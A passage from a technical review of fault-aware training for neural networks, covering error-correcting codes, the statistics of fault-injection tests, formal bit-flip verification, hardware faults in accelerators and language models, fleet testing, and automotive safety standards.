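Ma and Bloom wrote simplified versions of the competing methods. Their RedNet omits the original's extra protection for sensitive layers. DieHardNet targets wrong values in activations, which this experiment never injected, so its weak score does not contradict the earlier results on GPUs. Range restriction could have helped little, because its limits matched those the 8-bit format already imposes. The comparison also omits two of the most relevant alternatives, the hidden codes of Guan and colleagues and the random bit error training of Stutz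 and colleagues.

### When to combine training with error correction

The error rate largely determines whether fault-aware training adds anything to SECDED. If bits flip independently and SECDED repairs every word with one error, SECDED reduces the share of wrong bits from 0.01 percent to about 0.00006 percent, a factor of 160. It reduces a share of 0.1 percent to 0.006 percent, a factor of 16, and a share of 1 percent only to 0.47 percent, roughly half.

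At about that last error rate, the ordinary CIFAR10 classifier of Stutz and colleagues still misclassified a quarter of the images. A network they trained on new random errors at every step misclassified only 7.58 percent on a chip with over five times as many wrong bits. Training is thus the more effective protection for memory running far below its safe voltage, and SECDED's extra memory would use up part of the energy saved by lowering the voltage.

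Between these extremes, SECDED and fault-aware training work well together. SECDED repairs the common single errors, and training helps the network tolerate errors in the words SECDED cannot repair. When SECDED detects a double error, many systems stop the program, as a GPU did in the neutron beam tests. The software could instead set the damaged weights to zero and continue. Guan and colleagues tried a simple version with one check bit per weight, zeroing every weight that failed the check. With 0.1 percent of bits wrong, ResNet18 lost 4.35 points of accuracy instead of 73.0. A network trained with zeroed weights might lose even less.

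Training can also reduce the overhead of other protections by leaving less to protect. Selective channel replication needed far fewer copies after fault-aware training. Pranto and colleagues found that training with their curvature penalty left fewer critical weights, so existing defenses used less storage and running time.

Fault-aware training is a poor substitute for error correction when errors are rare and the hardware already has a working code, because it adds a training run, and perhaps some loss of clean accuracy, to prevent errors that the code already repairs. It is also a poor substitute when the weights are floating-point numbers with unprotected exponents, since a single flip can cause an error far larger than any that occurred in training. The same applies to the step sizes of a quantized network, which take up so little memory that protecting them with a code or three copies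 adds almost no overhead.

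## What a fault-injection test proves

Most of the accuracy figures for fault-aware training come from fault injection. Four different claims can follow from such a test, and they need different evidence:

- Averaged over random error patterns, the network misclassifies about 6 percent of images.
- On at least 99 chips in 100, it misclassifies fewer than 8 percent.
- No pattern of up to 320 flipped bits makes it misclassify more than 30 percent.
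- It labels one particular image correctly, whichever bit flips.

A good average can hide bad chips. If 99 chips in 100 misclassify 5 percent of images and the other misclassifies 90 percent, the average error is only 5.85 percent. A network can also work on nearly every chip and fail under a pattern that chance almost never produces. In the attack experiments, 160 chosen flips ruined the kind of classifier that lost only 7 points under 220,000 random flips.

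A claim about the worst pattern also needs a limit on the number of flips. If every bit can flip independently, every pattern has some chance of occurring, including one that flips all 44 million bits.

### Average accuracy over random patterns

Stutz and colleagues test each network on 9,000 images with 50 random error patterns, which stand for 50 chips, and report the average error. They also prove a limit on how far this average can lie below the true robust error, the chance of a wrong answer when both the image and the error pattern are new. With n test images, l error patterns and a confidence of 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the measured one by less than

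√(ln((n + 1)/δ)/n) × (√l + √n)/√l

The table gives this margin at 99 percent confidence, where δ is 0.01.

| Test images (n) | Error patterns (l) | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 50 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.7 |

Stutz and colleagues print δ = 0.99 beside the 4.1-point result, but the calculation gives 4.1 only with δ = 0.01. That value is also consistent with the confidence of at least 99 percent that they report elsewhere.

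The top row matches the paper's main experiments, where the margin is too wide to be useful. One network misclassified 6.12 percent of images when 1 percent of its bits were wrong, but the formula guarantees only that its true error is below about 62 percent.

Of the 56 points, the number of test images contributes 4 and the number of patterns contributes 52. The 52 points come from a step in the proof that requires the measured error rates of all 9,000 images to be close to their true values at once. Each image has only 50 outcomes, so some of these rates could be far off by chance. To limit the chance of this, the proof adds up the probabilities of a large deviation for each image (a union bound), and the total is small only if the margin is wide. With a million patterns, each rate would be very accurate and the patterns would contribute only 0.4 points, so narrowing the margin further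 would require more images.

The claim only requires the average over images to be accurate, which allows a tighter calculation. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its expected value. The inequality's standard form for numbers between 0 and 1 is tighter than the paper's and would reduce the 56 points to 40. Treating each pattern's error over all 9,000 images as one measurement reduces them to about 25.

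Even 25 points is pessimistic, because the inequality ignores how similar the measurements were. The errors from the 50 patterns had a standard deviation of only 0.13 points. With this spread, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.6 points, nearly all of it due to the limited number of images. This smaller margin is not proven, however, because 50 similar results cannot rule out a rare pattern that does great damage.

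Stutz and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a million patterns. The network's average error stayed at 6.12 percent, and the error of a network trained without clipping or injected errors moved only from 32.05 to 31.97 percent. The main experiments used the same 50 patterns for every network, which makes comparisons fair, but a network chosen for doing well on those patterns might do worse on new ones. The larger test also addressed this concern.

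### Accuracy on nearly every chip

A manufacturer needs to know how many of its chips will work. Engineers first have to define failure, for instance as a test error above 8 percent, and they should do so before the test. Suppose that a share q of all error patterns would cause a failure. The chance that l independent patterns all pass is (1 − q)^l. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for q gives the upper limit on the share of bad patterns at 95 percent confidence:

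q = 1 − 0.05^(1/l)

If the true share were higher than this, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

| Patterns tested, all passing | Upper limit on bad patterns | Possible bad chips among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6,300 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

When more than a few dozen patterns are tested and none fail, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number tested. One failure among 50 patterns raises the limit from 5.8 percent to 9.1 percent.

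Stutz and colleagues report averages and standard deviations, not the number of patterns that exceeded some limit. These figures still put an upper limit on that number, because in any distribution at most a share 1/(1 + k²) of the values can lie k or more standard deviations above the mean. In the test with a million patterns, one network had an average error of 6.12 percent and a standard deviation of 0.14 points. An error of 8 percent is more than 13 standard deviations above that average, so at most about 0.6 percent of patterns can raise the error that high. For the network trained without clipping or injected errors, the standard deviation was 6.35 points, and as many as 38 percent of patterns could push its error above 40 percent.

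### Independent patterns from the right error model

These calculations hold for any distribution of errors, even if the bits within a pattern depend on each other. But the patterns must be independent of one another and come from the distribution that real chips follow.

Repeated tests of one chip do not count as tests of several chips. Stutz and colleagues placed the weights at different positions in the memory of the same measured chip and averaged the results. This shows how much the position matters, but all the results share that chip's defects. Testing one chip at several voltages has the same problem, because most cells that fail at one voltage also fail at lower ones. The sample is therefore three chips. Even if all three had passed, up to 63 percent of chips could still be bad.

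Sampling from the wrong distribution is worse, because more samples do not help. The table compares the average error over a million patterns from the random model with the error on the three real chips.

| Training | Random model, 1% of bits wrong | Chip 1, 0.9% | Chip 2, 1% | Chip 3, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping or injected errors | 31.97% | 23.57% | 74.00% | 80.49% |
| Clipping | 6.52% | 6.52% | 8.97% | 16.14% |
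| Clipping and injected errors | 6.12% | 6.14% | 7.34% | 8.63% |

Chip 1 behaved much as the model predicted. On chip 3, which had only half as many wrong bits as the simulated chips, the network trained with clipping alone misclassified about 2.5 times as many images as predicted. The most robust network had an error of 8.63 percent, though the simulations suggested that almost no chip would reach 8 percent. Injecting random errors during training still helped on all three chips, so the model was useful for training even though it was wrong, but it was misleading for estimating how many chips would fail. A reliable estimate would need measurements from many more chips.

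### How many faults to inject

Tests of transient faults usually measure how often a fault changes the network's answer, given that a fault has occurred. There are too many possible faults to try them all, since a particle can strike any bit at any moment of the calculation. Statistical fault injection tries a random sample instead. The number of injections required is

N = z² × s(1 − s)/e²

where s is the share of faults that change the answer, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence or 2.58 for 99 percent. Engineers do not know s in advance, so they usually assume 0.5, which gives the largest N. A margin of one percentage point then takes 9,604 injections at 95 percent confidence and about 16,600 at 99 percent. A margin of a tenth of a point takes 100 times as many.

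When the list of possible faults is long, the number of injections required for a one-point margin hardly depends on the size of the network. For 44 million possible single-bit flips, correcting exactly for the length of the list lowers the requirement from 9,604 to 9,602. Sampling saves little when the list is short. The one-bit network of Zahid and colleagues has 3,840 stuck-channel faults, and a one-point margin would still require injecting 2,743 of them.

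A margin of one percentage point is too wide when critical errors are rare. DieHardNet had 2 critical errors in 2,000 injections, which gives a 95 percent confidence range of about 0.01 to 0.36 percent for the true share. Measuring a share of 0.1 percent to within a tenth of its value would take about 384,000 injections, or 266 days at one minute each. Showing only that the share is below 0.1 percent takes far fewer, because 3,000 injections without a critical error are enough, by the same formula as for chips.

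A random sample can also include too few flips in the layers that matter most. In Stutz and colleagues' CIFAR10 classifier, the last layer has 2,570 of the 5.5 million weights, so 9,604 random flips would hit it four or five times. In their attacks, this layer and the first convolutional layer were particularly vulnerable. Sampling each layer separately avoids the problem, and engineers can then weight each layer's result by its number of bits to get a figure for the whole network.

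The result is an average over the faults on the list. To estimate how often a device will give wrong answers, engineers must multiply this average by the fault rate. If a device suffers ten faults a year and 0.1 percent of them change an answer, it will give one wrong answer per century on average.

### Testing every fault, and searching for the worst

When the list of possible faults is short, engineers can test every one and find the worst case exactly, as Zahid and colleagues did for single stuck channels. The worst fault in the ordinarily trained one-bit network lowered accuracy to 50.83 percent and was in a layer with only 64 channels. No fault in any other layer lowered accuracy below 76 percent. A random sample of 50 of the 3,840 faults would have had a 1.3 percent chance of including the worst one.

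Under this error model, the only remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, with 95 percent confidence, accuracy on new images is at most 2.4 points below the measured accuracy for all 3,840 faults at once. The fault-aware network, with a measured worst case of 81.26 percent, should stay above about 78.9 percent, provided nobody used the test images to choose the training settings. The union bound loosens the result only slightly because each fault has 10,000 outcomes, whereas each image in the bound of Stutz and colleagues had 50.

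Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical when several faults can occur together. The same network has 7.4 million possible pairs of stuck channels, which is 1,919 times as many tests as for single channels, and 9.4 billion possible triples.

For longer lists, engineers have to search for harmful patterns, and a failed search proves very little, as the attacks on stored weights showed. Stutz and colleagues raised their clipped network's error to 60.76 percent with 320 flips by searching only the first convolutional layer. Searches that could change any weight reached at most 35.20 percent, even though the same flips were allowed.

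### Formal proofs

Engineers can also test the network on a single image under randomly sampled error patterns. If the label stays correct under 3,000 patterns, the chance that a new random pattern changes it is below 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A formal proof, by contrast, can establish that no error in a defined set changes the label.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, introduced BFAVerifier, the first tool to do this for bit flips in quantized networks. It takes one image, or all the images within a small distance of it, and considers an attacker who can flip up to 1, 2 or 4 bits in a single weight or bias. It then either proves that no such attack changes the label or finds one that does:

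1. For each parameter, the tool finds ranges that contain every value the flips could produce. For example, one flip can turn a 4-bit weight of −1, stored as 1111, into 7, −5, −3 or −2.
2. It carries these ranges through the network layer by layer and calculates a lower and an upper limit for every neuron.
3. If the correct label's score always stays above the others, the parameter is safe. If not, the tool splits the ranges into smaller ones and tries again.
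4. An exact solver handles the parameters that remain. It either finds an image and a set of flips that change the label or proves that none exist.

The limits in step 2 include some values that can never occur, so the tool may miss a safe parameter at that stage, but it never marks an unsafe one as safe. Working with ranges also saves time, because an attacker who can flip up to four bits can change an 8-bit parameter in 162 ways. In one set of tests on 8-bit networks, checking every change separately took 488 hours of GPU time, while BFAVerifier took 15.

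The exact solver can be slow. Zhang and colleagues prove that the verification problem is NP-complete, so solving time can grow steeply with network size. They gave the solver one hour per case. The table shows results for networks that recognize handwritten digits and for ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The row for the smallest digit networks covers only 8-bit versions, exact images and a single flipped bit.

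| Networks | Cases | Proved safe | Attack found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Digits, 30 to 250 hidden neurons | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| Digits, 300 hidden neurons | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digits, 500 hidden neurons | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

The ACAS Xu results show that a network can tolerate nearly all faults and still fail under some. On average, 98.0 to 99.9 percent of the parameters were safe, depending on the property tested. But in 133 of 165 cases at least one parameter was unsafe, although every network had satisfied the property before any bits flipped. Network size was a poor predictor of safety. Among the small digit networks, one with 150 hidden neurons was safe on all 20 images, while one with 250 was vulnerable on all 20.

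Proving a network safe gets much harder as the input region grows. For exact images, the tool proved 239 of 240 cases safe in the networks with 300 and 500 hidden neurons and found an attack in the remaining case. When each image could also vary by the largest amount tested, the tool ran out of time on 39 of 120 cases with 4-bit weights.

Proofs for a whole test set would take a long time even for these networks, which have only about 100,000 to 120,000 parameters. Exact analysis of one image took about 12 minutes on one GPU, so 9,000 images would take about 75 days. Zhang and colleagues also analyzed networks with up to 5,120 hidden neurons, but there they checked a random sample of at most 100 weights and 100 biases per layer. Across all the digit networks, they proved 95 to 99 percent of the sampled parameters safe, which does not prove any whole network safe.

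A proof from BFAVerifier covers one damaged parameter and one image, or images very close to it. With 1 percent of bits wrong, an 8-bit network of 120,000 parameters would have about 9,600 errors. Extending the proof to two damaged parameters, with up to four flipped bits in each, would mean covering about 190 trillion combinations for each image.

Other certificates cover only small changes, but to every weight at once. Stutz and colleagues cite one from 2020 by Weng, Zhao and colleagues. These certificates suit bit errors poorly, because bit errors change a few weights by a large amount and leave most intact. A limit wide enough to include a flipped sign bit would allow every weight in the layer to change by more than the largest positive weight, and hardly any network could still give the same answer.

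## What fault-aware training leaves uncovered in deployed systems

Fault-injection tests and formal proofs cover only the errors in their error model, and a tensor-level error model includes only wrong weights and activations. A running accelerator also holds instructions, memory addresses and settings. If a fault corrupts one of those, the chip may do the wrong calculation or stop, and a network with error-tolerant weights will often fail just as an ordinary network would.

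### Faults outside the weights and activations

The table lists the main faults that a tensor-level model usually omits.

| Corrupted item | What it normally does | Effect of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Program counter | Holds the location of the next instruction | The processor skips or repeats work, runs the wrong code, or hangs |
| Address | Tells an instruction where to read or write | The chip reads the wrong data or overwrites something else, and an illegal address crashes the program |
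| Memory-transfer descriptor | Gives the source, destination and size of a block of data to copy | A layer receives the wrong data or only part of it |
| Quantization scale | Converts stored integers back into weights or activations | Every value in the layer changes by the same factor |
| Wide accumulator | Holds a running sum in 32 bits | The sum can change by over a billion, which pushes the activation to the end of its range |

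Training software can inject the last two. However, Vinck and colleagues found that errors in 32-bit values made training unstable, so they left those values to hardware protection. The first three have no direct counterpart in the software, which can only imitate some of their effects, for example by setting a large part of a layer's output to zero.

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, measured what such faults do to a program's output. They simulated the logic gates of a data-center GPU, held one randomly chosen point in the circuit at 0 or 1, and ran 63 small test programs. The simulations produced about 25,000 cases of silent data corruption and 28,000 crashes, hangs or detected errors. Faults in control circuits often corrupted 20 to 75 percent of the output of one multiprocessor, a large block of the GPU's processing units. Faults in arithmetic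 units usually corrupted much less.

Of the 600 million corrupted values, 51 percent had become zero and only 1 percent were infinite or NaN. A filter for NaN values, like the one in DieHardNet, would miss nearly all the corrupted values. Most of the remaining values had several flipped bits, so an error model that flips one bit per value also fits these errors poorly.

Zeros were common partly because the output memory in the test started out filled with them, so a skipped calculation left a zero behind. In a real program, the same fault could leave old data from an earlier calculation, which a network trained on zeroed values might not tolerate.

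### An accelerator under electromagnetic pulses

In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) tested a real device, a USB accelerator for running neural networks near a camera or other sensor. They removed its casing, placed a 1-millimeter coil just above the chip, and sent a single 160-nanosecond pulse through the coil. Such a pulse induces brief currents in the chip's wiring, which can flip stored bits, upset the timing of a calculation or disturb the control circuits.

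They first searched about 16,000 trials for positions and voltages that caused errors. They then tested three ordinary ImageNet classifiers at one sensitive position. Each trial reloaded the network, delivered one pulse and classified 512 images. The pulse came either one second after classification started or one second before, while the device was idle with the network already loaded. The table shows each outcome as a rounded percentage of the 256 trials in each row.

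| Network | Timing of the pulse | Collapse | Device stopped | Small change in accuracy | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | While classifying | 24% | 19% | under 1% | 57% |
| ResNet-18 | While idle | 18% | 13% | 0% | 68% |
| ResNet-50 | While classifying | 31% | 19% | 3% | 48% |
| ResNet-50 | While idle | 27% | 20% | 0% | 54% |
| VGG-11 | While classifying | 19% | 40% | 16% | 25% |
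| VGG-11 | While idle | 29% | 12% | 23% | 36% |

In 18 to 31 percent of trials, accuracy fell from over 70 percent to below 5 percent and stayed there until someone reloaded the network. The device kept returning answers with no sign of the failure. Pulses to the idle device caused these failures about as often, so checking the network only when it is loaded is not enough.

The experiment could not locate the damage, which may have been in the weights, the instructions, or settings such as scaling factors and memory-transfer descriptors. Kučerák and colleagues recorded the full outputs of ResNet-50 after 22 collapses. In 12 of them, some scores had reached the limit of the number format and every image received the same label. In the other 10, the scores looked normal but the network favored a few labels.

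The researchers chose a position where pulses often caused errors, so these rates do not predict failures in normal use. When they sent pulses to 2,750 random positions on an idle device, only three caused a clear collapse. They tested a single stick and did not run an equally long series of trials without pulses. None of the networks had fault-aware training, so the study does not measure how much such training would have helped. The training might have helped with damaged weights, but a damaged instruction would probably ruin a fault-aware network too.

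Kučerák and colleagues suggest a different check for each kind of failure. A watchdog timer detects a stopped device, and a restart restores it. Classifying a reference image with a known answer detects most collapses, and reloading the network repairs them. Small changes in accuracy are the hardest to detect, and finding them may require a second accelerator that runs the same network.

One reference image is not always enough. In one collapse where the scores looked normal, the damaged network still agreed with the intact one on about 23 percent of images, so a single random reference image would miss the collapse that often. Three would all miss it about 1.2 percent of the time. The interval between checks also matters, because a camera that takes 30 images per second and checks itself once a minute could give 1,800 wrong answers before the next check.

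### Error rates change in service

An error rate measured before deployment may not hold afterward. Meta (2025) reports that silent errors depend on a device's voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age, and that some devices fail tests only after months of use. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar et al., 2026) describes defects that slow a circuit slightly, so that it gives wrong results only at certain voltages or frequencies.

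Memory running below its safe voltage is especially sensitive to small voltage drops because its error rate rises exponentially as the voltage falls. If the rate increases tenfold for every 50-millivolt drop, a 15-millivolt drop doubles it. Noto's MobileNetV1 lost most of its accuracy when the error rate rose to twice the one used in training.

Engineers can leave a margin by training at a higher error rate than they expect, which usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. They can also vary the error rate during training. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) extends noisy training in this way to cover analog noise that changes with temperature.

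#### Software updates

A software update can change the errors even if the hardware stays the same. A new compiler may store the same weights at different addresses or assign a layer's channels to different processing elements. For a network trained on new random errors at every step, this is like moving to another chip with the same error rate. But a network trained for one fault map may fail, because if its zeroed weights no longer line up with the broken multipliers, those multipliers remove weights that the network needs.

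A network trained with a hardware fault may come to depend on it. In *ML Accelerator Reliability*, Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues (2025) describe training AlexNet while simulating an accelerator with one stuck bit in the weight circuitry of a single processing element. Accuracy on the training images, measured with the fault present, looked normal, but accuracy on other images, measured without the fault, kept falling as training continued. They suspect the network had adapted to the fault and performed poorly once it was gone. Their slides report this result for one stuck bit, and they were still studying when it happens.

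#### Monitoring the error rate

Accuracy is a poor warning of rising hardware error rates in a fault-aware network, because it falls little at first. When Noto raised the error rate from 1 to 3 percent, the accuracy of the MobileNetV1 trained at a 5 percent error rate fell by less than one point. Deployed systems also rarely have correct labels to compare with their answers, so engineers need to measure the hardware errors directly.

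A device can measure its memory error rate by writing a known pattern to reserved cells and counting the wrong bits. The canary cells in MATIC serve the same purpose. With 10,000 test bits, an error rate of 1 percent gives about 100 errors, with a standard deviation of about 10 if the errors are independent. A rate of 2 percent gives about 200, so the test would detect the change. The test cells should be spread across the memory, because faulty cells sometimes line up in columns.

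A device can test its arithmetic circuits by running calculations with known results or by checking its normal calculations. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a tool that records the device, layer, row and column of every error it finds. An operator can compare these records across the fleet and remove a device that is getting worse. After a software update, the complete system also needs to rerun its reference inputs, preferably at the temperatures and voltages it will meet in use.

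### Hardware faults in language models

Language models run mostly on GPUs, where a fault can corrupt a memory address as easily as a number in a calculation. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of fault by flipping bits in the registers that GPU instructions use. They tested six models from the GPT2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They counted any change in the generated tokens as a wrong output, even if the answer still made sense.

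Averaged over the six models, 21.7 percent of runs crashed or gave a wrong output with one flipped bit, and 85.6 percent did with eight. If each flip independently had a 21.7 percent chance of causing a failure, the expected failure rate with eight flips would be 85.9 percent, so there is little sign that the flips combined to cause additional failures.

Most failures were crashes, mainly from illegal addresses and register numbers, which training the weights cannot prevent. In a separate set of 3,000 single-fault runs per model, Chai and colleagues found 200 silent wrong outputs, or about 1.1 percent of runs if that count covers all six models. Numerical errors caused 89 percent of these wrong outputs, and address errors caused the other 11 percent. In one example, a bit flip in an address sent a correct result to the wrong place in memory.

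Silent errors depended heavily on which bit flipped. Flips in the lower bits changed the output in about 1 percent of runs or fewer, while flips in the top exponent bit did so in 23 to 24 percent of runs on the most sensitive models. The final layer, which scores the possible next tokens, was the most vulnerable part of the model, and the normalization layers were the least.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect on answers rather than individual tokens, using models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters and one bit flip per question. Without faults, the models solved 42.4 percent of a set of programming problems on average. Flipping a bit in an activation while the model was processing the prompt lowered this to 40.2 percent, and flipping a bit in a weight lowered it to 38.2 percent. The wrong weight does more harm because the model uses it for every token it generates. On multiple-choice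 questions, the first token usually decides the answer, so faults after that token had almost no effect.

### Training language models with injected faults

Few researchers have trained language models to tolerate faults, and their models are small by commercial standards. In the largest effort with simulated digital faults, *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), McCourt, Fiete and Chuang used 40,000 GPU-hours to train thousands of models with 8 million to 930 million parameters.

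The error model assumes a chip that runs its arithmetic at very low voltage and detects its own mistakes. The chip keeps each number together with its remainder after division by a fixed number, such as 3. When it multiplies 7 by 8, the remainders are 1 and 2, so the result should have a remainder of 1 × 2 = 2. The correct answer, 56, has a remainder of 2, but 57 has a remainder of 0, which reveals the error. This check misses errors that are multiples of 3, so real designs use more or larger divisors.

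The simulated chip makes this check after every four multiplications. If the check fails, the chip discards those four products and continues from the previous sum. Any detected arithmetic error, however large, therefore becomes four missing products. During training, software imitates this by randomly setting blocks of four values to zero. The probability p of losing a block ranged from 0 to 20 percent.

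Models trained with faults lost almost no performance until the fault rate in testing exceeded the rate in training. Models trained without faults deteriorated as soon as faults appeared, and with enough faults, more training data could make them worse. However, models trained at higher fault rates needed more text to reach the same quality.

McCourt and colleagues also compared each fault-trained model with a fault-free model that predicts text equally well. If a fault-trained model with 100 million weights matches a fault-free one with 40 million, its useful capacity is 40 percent. At a given fault rate, useful capacity first fell as models grew, then began to rise. If the rise continues, large models could tolerate faults without wasting most of their weights. McCourt and colleagues present this as a conjecture and estimate that testing it at around 100 billion weights would take about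 100 million GPU-hours, 2,500 times what they used.

The experiments left several parts of the models free of faults, including the embeddings (which turn tokens into lists of numbers), the normalization steps and the final layer. These parts account for little of the computation in a large model, so they could plausibly run on reliable hardware. But Chai and colleagues found that the final layer was the most vulnerable part in their study, and the results from McCourt and colleagues do not show that it tolerates faults.

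Similar work adapts existing models to analog hardware. Büchel and colleagues retrained models with up to about 3 billion parameters on simulated noise. *Atleus* (2025) keeps the original weights fixed, injects noise into them, and trains only small added matrices, which cut the accuracy lost to noise to under 0.5 percent. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) also avoids retraining the full model. *ReaLM* (2025), which proposes hardware checks for language models, describes fault-aware fine-tuning as hard to scale.

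### What data center operators do

Operators of large data centers mostly look for faulty devices and remove them. Meta reports silent data corruption in about one device per thousand, compared with a historical rate of one per million for bit flips from soft errors. Mitra and colleagues estimate about the same rate of silent corruption in Google's data centers. Tyagi and colleagues cite reports that silent corruption interrupted a Meta training run six times in 54 days, and that Google expected an event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

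Hardware faults that occur during training are no substitute for fault-aware training, because a defective GPU adds its own errors to one run and the finished model will usually run on other devices. Tyagi and colleagues simulated such defects in 7,664 training runs, using error patterns from the design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU. The models tolerated faults that occurred rarely, but faults in some critical circuits made training fail even at moderate rates, depending on the number format.

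#### Fleet testing

Meta uses three methods to find defective devices. One tests machines during maintenance and covers the fleet every 45 to 60 days. Another runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet within days. The third detects suspicious patterns in program errors without running tests, and Meta reports that it outperforms the test-based methods by 41 percent.

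Meta (2022) found that tests run alongside normal work could detect 70 percent of the corruption in its fleet within 15 days, while maintenance tests might take six months to find the same errors. The slower maintenance tests are still necessary because only they could find the remaining 30 percent.

#### Checking matrix products

Software can also check each calculation. Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, and the column sums of a correct product AB equal the column sums of A multiplied by B. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), so its column sums are 62 and 72. Multiplying the column sums of A, 4 and 6, by B gives the same two numbers. If a fault turns the 50 into 58, the second column sum becomes 80 and no longer matches.

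For two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, the check needs only about 1/4,096 as many multiplications as computing the product. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two results differ slightly even without faults. The software therefore has to ignore differences below a threshold, which misses small errors if it is too high and causes false alarms if it is too low. With integers, the comparison can be exact.

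Other checks look for harmful errors during model training. *TrainSDC* combines two such checks, one of which repeats part of a calculation, and replays a training step when either raises an alarm. On Llama 3.2-1B, the checks detected 43 percent of the faults that corrupted 10 numbers and 86 percent of those that corrupted 100,000. Across this model and a smaller one, they raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. Like fleet tests, these checks protect a model without changing how it is trained.

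### What safety standards ask

For systems used in cars or factories, manufacturers must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Both separate random hardware failures, whose rates engineers can estimate, from systematic failures such as design and software mistakes. As Kučerák and colleagues explain, the standards allow some failures, but manufacturers must identify how the hardware can fail, estimate how often, and detect or mitigate failures that would exceed the permitted rate. According to Zahid and colleagues, the usual method is to analyze how each component can fail, what effects each failure would have, and whether it can be detected.

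The highest level of IEC 61508 allows fewer than 10 dangerous failures per billion hours for a system in continuous use. ISO 26262 sets a similar target for the most critical vehicle functions and calls for at least 99 percent of the relevant hardware faults to be harmless or covered by a safety mechanism.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It covers random hardware errors, systematic errors, and wrong outputs from a network on working hardware. The third category matters for most networks in the experiments on fault-aware training. For example, the most robust CIFAR10 classifiers of Stutz and colleagues misclassify about 5 percent of images before any bit flips, which would be far too many for a safety function that depended on every answer.

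#### Why tolerance is only one input

A hypothetical example shows how these demands interact. Suppose an accelerator has 500 faults per billion hours: 400 data faults, which affect weights or activations, and 100 faults in control circuits. In an ordinary network, 10 percent of the data faults cause a dangerous wrong answer, and fault-aware training lowers this to 1 percent. Half of the control faults are dangerous unless a monitor detects them. The monitor has a diagnostic coverage of 90 percent, meaning it detects 90 percent of the dangerous control faults.

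| System | Dangerous data faults | Dangerous control faults | Total per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Fault-aware network | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| Ordinary network with monitor | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Fault-aware network with monitor | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Fault-aware training removes 90 percent of the dangerous data faults, but alone it lowers the total number of dangerous faults only from 90 to 54. Adding the monitor brings the total below 10, but 9 dangerous faults out of 500 still leave only 98.2 percent harmless or covered, short of the 99 percent target. The limit of 10 also applies to everything the safety function relies on, including the camera and the steering electronics, so the accelerator would use up nearly all of it.

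The tolerance figure in this calculation is also only as accurate as its error model. DieHardNet's gain was far smaller in a neutron beam than in simulation, so using the simulated figure in a safety case would greatly understate the number of dangerous failures.

If nobody monitors the faults, a fault-aware network may keep working with a permanent fault and show no sign of it. A second fault may then be more than the network can tolerate. ISO 26262 calls such a hidden fault latent and sets a separate target for detecting latent faults, so the system should report a fault even when the network's answers are still right.

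Detection helps only if the system reaches a safe state in time. A car might slow down using other sensors or hand control to the driver, and the time available depends on the hazard. The watchdog in the Neural Compute Stick experiment waited five seconds before restarting the device, which was fast enough in a laboratory, but a car at 100 kilometers per hour travels about 139 meters in that time. A fault-aware network may keep giving usable answers while the car slows down, but not if the hardware accelerator has stopped.
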